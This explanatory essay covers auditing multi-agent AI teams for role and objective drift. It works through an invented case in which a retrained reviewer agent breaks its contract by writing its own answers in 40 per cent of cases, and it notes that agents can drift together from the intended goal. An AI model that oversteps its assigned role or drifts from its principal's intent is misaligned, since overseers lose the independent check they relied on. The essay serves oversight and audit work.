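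Two organisations could, for instance, run identical mathematics teams that produce identical logs. Only one has promised its customers that a second agent checks every answer, and its prompts don't mention the promise. If the reviewer starts replacing the solver's answers with its own, this undermines only that organisation's goal, and an auditor needs to see the promise to recognise the difference. The proof doesn't show how often such cases occur, and a monitor can still be right most of the time.

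Asking the agents whether they are still serving the goal would give an audit only weak evidence, even if the planner, solver and reviewer all agreed that they were. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how agents can adapt to one another's interpretation of a task until their shared interpretation no longer matches what the person who set the task intended. This can happen even if each agent reasons validly from what the others have told it.

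An audit can hold an agent to its role to test whether departing from that role affects the score, and it can reverse a design choice to test whether that choice caused the departure. Neither test can establish whether the change is objective drift.

### An invented case

The numbers in this case are invented. A designer retrains the mathematics team after changing one part of its reward. The reviewer used to earn reward for accurate verdicts, and now it shares a reward for correct final answers. After retraining, the reviewer writes its own answer in 40 per cent of cases, up from 5 per cent. The team's accuracy rises from 70 to 76 per cent. Repeat runs of an unchanged setup differ by up to 3 percentage points on either measure.

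The role contract predates the retraining. It requires the reviewer to approve or reject answers and forbids it from writing them, and no one has authorised an exception. The share of cases in which the reviewer breaks this rule has risen by 35 percentage points, nearly 12 times the noise, so this is role drift.

The auditor then restricts the reviewer to its role by removing the reviewer's answers from its messages and sending rejected work back to the solver. Accuracy falls to 71 per cent, so five of the six points gained depend on the reviewer going beyond its role. The remaining point is smaller than the noise, so it may not be a real gain.

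However, the restriction might lower accuracy for another reason, such as by deleting useful comments along with the answers. The auditor can test this by applying the restriction to the old team, whose reviewer rarely wrote answers. If the old team's accuracy fell from 70 to 66 per cent, the restriction would probably be removing useful material, and the five-point figure would be unreliable. In this example, the old team's accuracy stays at 70 per cent.

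An audit also needs enough test problems to tell a real gain from chance. If the old and new teams each answered a different set of 200 problems, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the six-point gain would extend almost 9 points on either side, so the true gain could be zero. With 1,000 problems each, it would extend about 4 points. Giving both teams the same problems usually makes the comparison more precise.

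Next, the designer trains five seeds with the new reward and five more with the old reward, keeping everything else unchanged. The reviewer often writes its own answers in four of the new-reward teams and in none of the old-reward teams. If the reward made no difference, the probability that all four affected teams would be in the new-reward group is 5/210, or about 0.024. If one old-reward team had also been affected, the probability that at least four of the five affected teams would be in the new-reward group would have been about 0.10, which is much weaker evidence.

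The auditor can conclude that the new reward design favours role drift. The fifth seed shows that role drift is likely but not inevitable under this design. Whether the role drift is also objective drift depends on what the designer wanted from the review.

| What the designer recorded before retraining | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the correctness of the final answer matters | Role drift, but not objective drift |
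| An agent that did not write the answer must check it | Role drift and objective drift |
| Nothing about whether the review must be independent | Role drift, with objective drift undetermined |

Under the first goal, the reviewer has taken on a useful emergent role, and the designer could change the contract to allow it. Under the second, up to 40 per cent of answers now lack the independent check that the goal requires, and higher accuracy doesn't replace that check. Restoring the separation would lower accuracy by about five points, at least until the solver improves.

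More runs wouldn't turn the third verdict into a yes or no, because someone with authority over the goal has to say whether independent review matters. Li and colleagues argue that an organisation should decide in advance who has that authority, what information a judgment needs, and who will do the checking.

### Contracts written after the fact

If the missing contract is written after the reviewer's behaviour is known, comparing the behaviour with it cannot test for drift, because the contract reflects what its author thinks of the result. An auditor who knows that the reviewer writes answers can make that a breach by forbidding it, while a designer who likes the extra accuracy can write a contract that allows it.

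An auditor who writes the contract after seeing an agent's behaviour can also mistake noise for drift. Suppose the auditor tracks 20 independent features of that behaviour, and each has a 5 per cent chance of crossing its alarm threshold when nothing has changed. The probability that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the auditor then writes a rule about whichever feature crossed, an agent that has not changed can appear to have broken its contract.

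When no contract exists, the auditor can ask someone who hasn't seen the results to reconstruct the intended role from older evidence, such as the original prompts, permissions and design notes. The reconstruction might be wrong, so it supports a weaker verdict than a contract that people approved at the time. The organisation can then adopt a new contract that applies to behaviour from that date onwards. It should keep every version, because without the old text an auditor couldn't tell whether the agent or the contract had changed.

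### Cost and missing access

The hypothetical audit needed ten training runs to answer one question about cause. For a large model, this could cost far more than the problem is worth, so the designer might reasonably stop after establishing role drift and decide whether to tolerate it. A team of prompted models is cheaper to test because the auditor can restore an old prompt without training anything.

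*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) points out that MI9, a framework for monitoring agents as they run, depends on detailed records of the agents' actions, statistical baselines, and software that enforces policies. It also cites an observation that midsize organisations have limited resources and lack in-house AI expertise. Such an organisation can still write a dated role contract, save its logs and repeat a few runs, which is enough for the first two checks.

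The acceptable level of risk determines how often someone has to check. In the model that Li and colleagues use, each unit of work is correct with probability at least p, provided that all the earlier ones were. The probability that L units in a row are correct is then at least pᴸ. If this must be no lower than a target τ, the greatest distance between checks is

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and a target of 0.5, the team can complete 13 units between checks. Raising the target to 0.9 reduces this to 2. The result depends heavily on p, which the organisation has to estimate for its own work.

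Many organisations rent their models and have no access to the weights. They can still compare messages with a contract, repeat runs, and restrict what an agent passes to its teammates, but they usually can't change the training reward or the seed. If the reviewer's behaviour changes after the supplier updates the model, an auditor may be able to establish role drift but can't determine what in training caused it.

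IMDA advises organisations to ask outside suppliers for records of tool calls and access, and to consider alternatives or a narrower use if these are missing. Access to the old version of the model would also help. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as originally approved and occasionally giving it a sample of current work. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the organisation can replay its recorded outputs, but these can't show how the old reviewer would have handled new problems.
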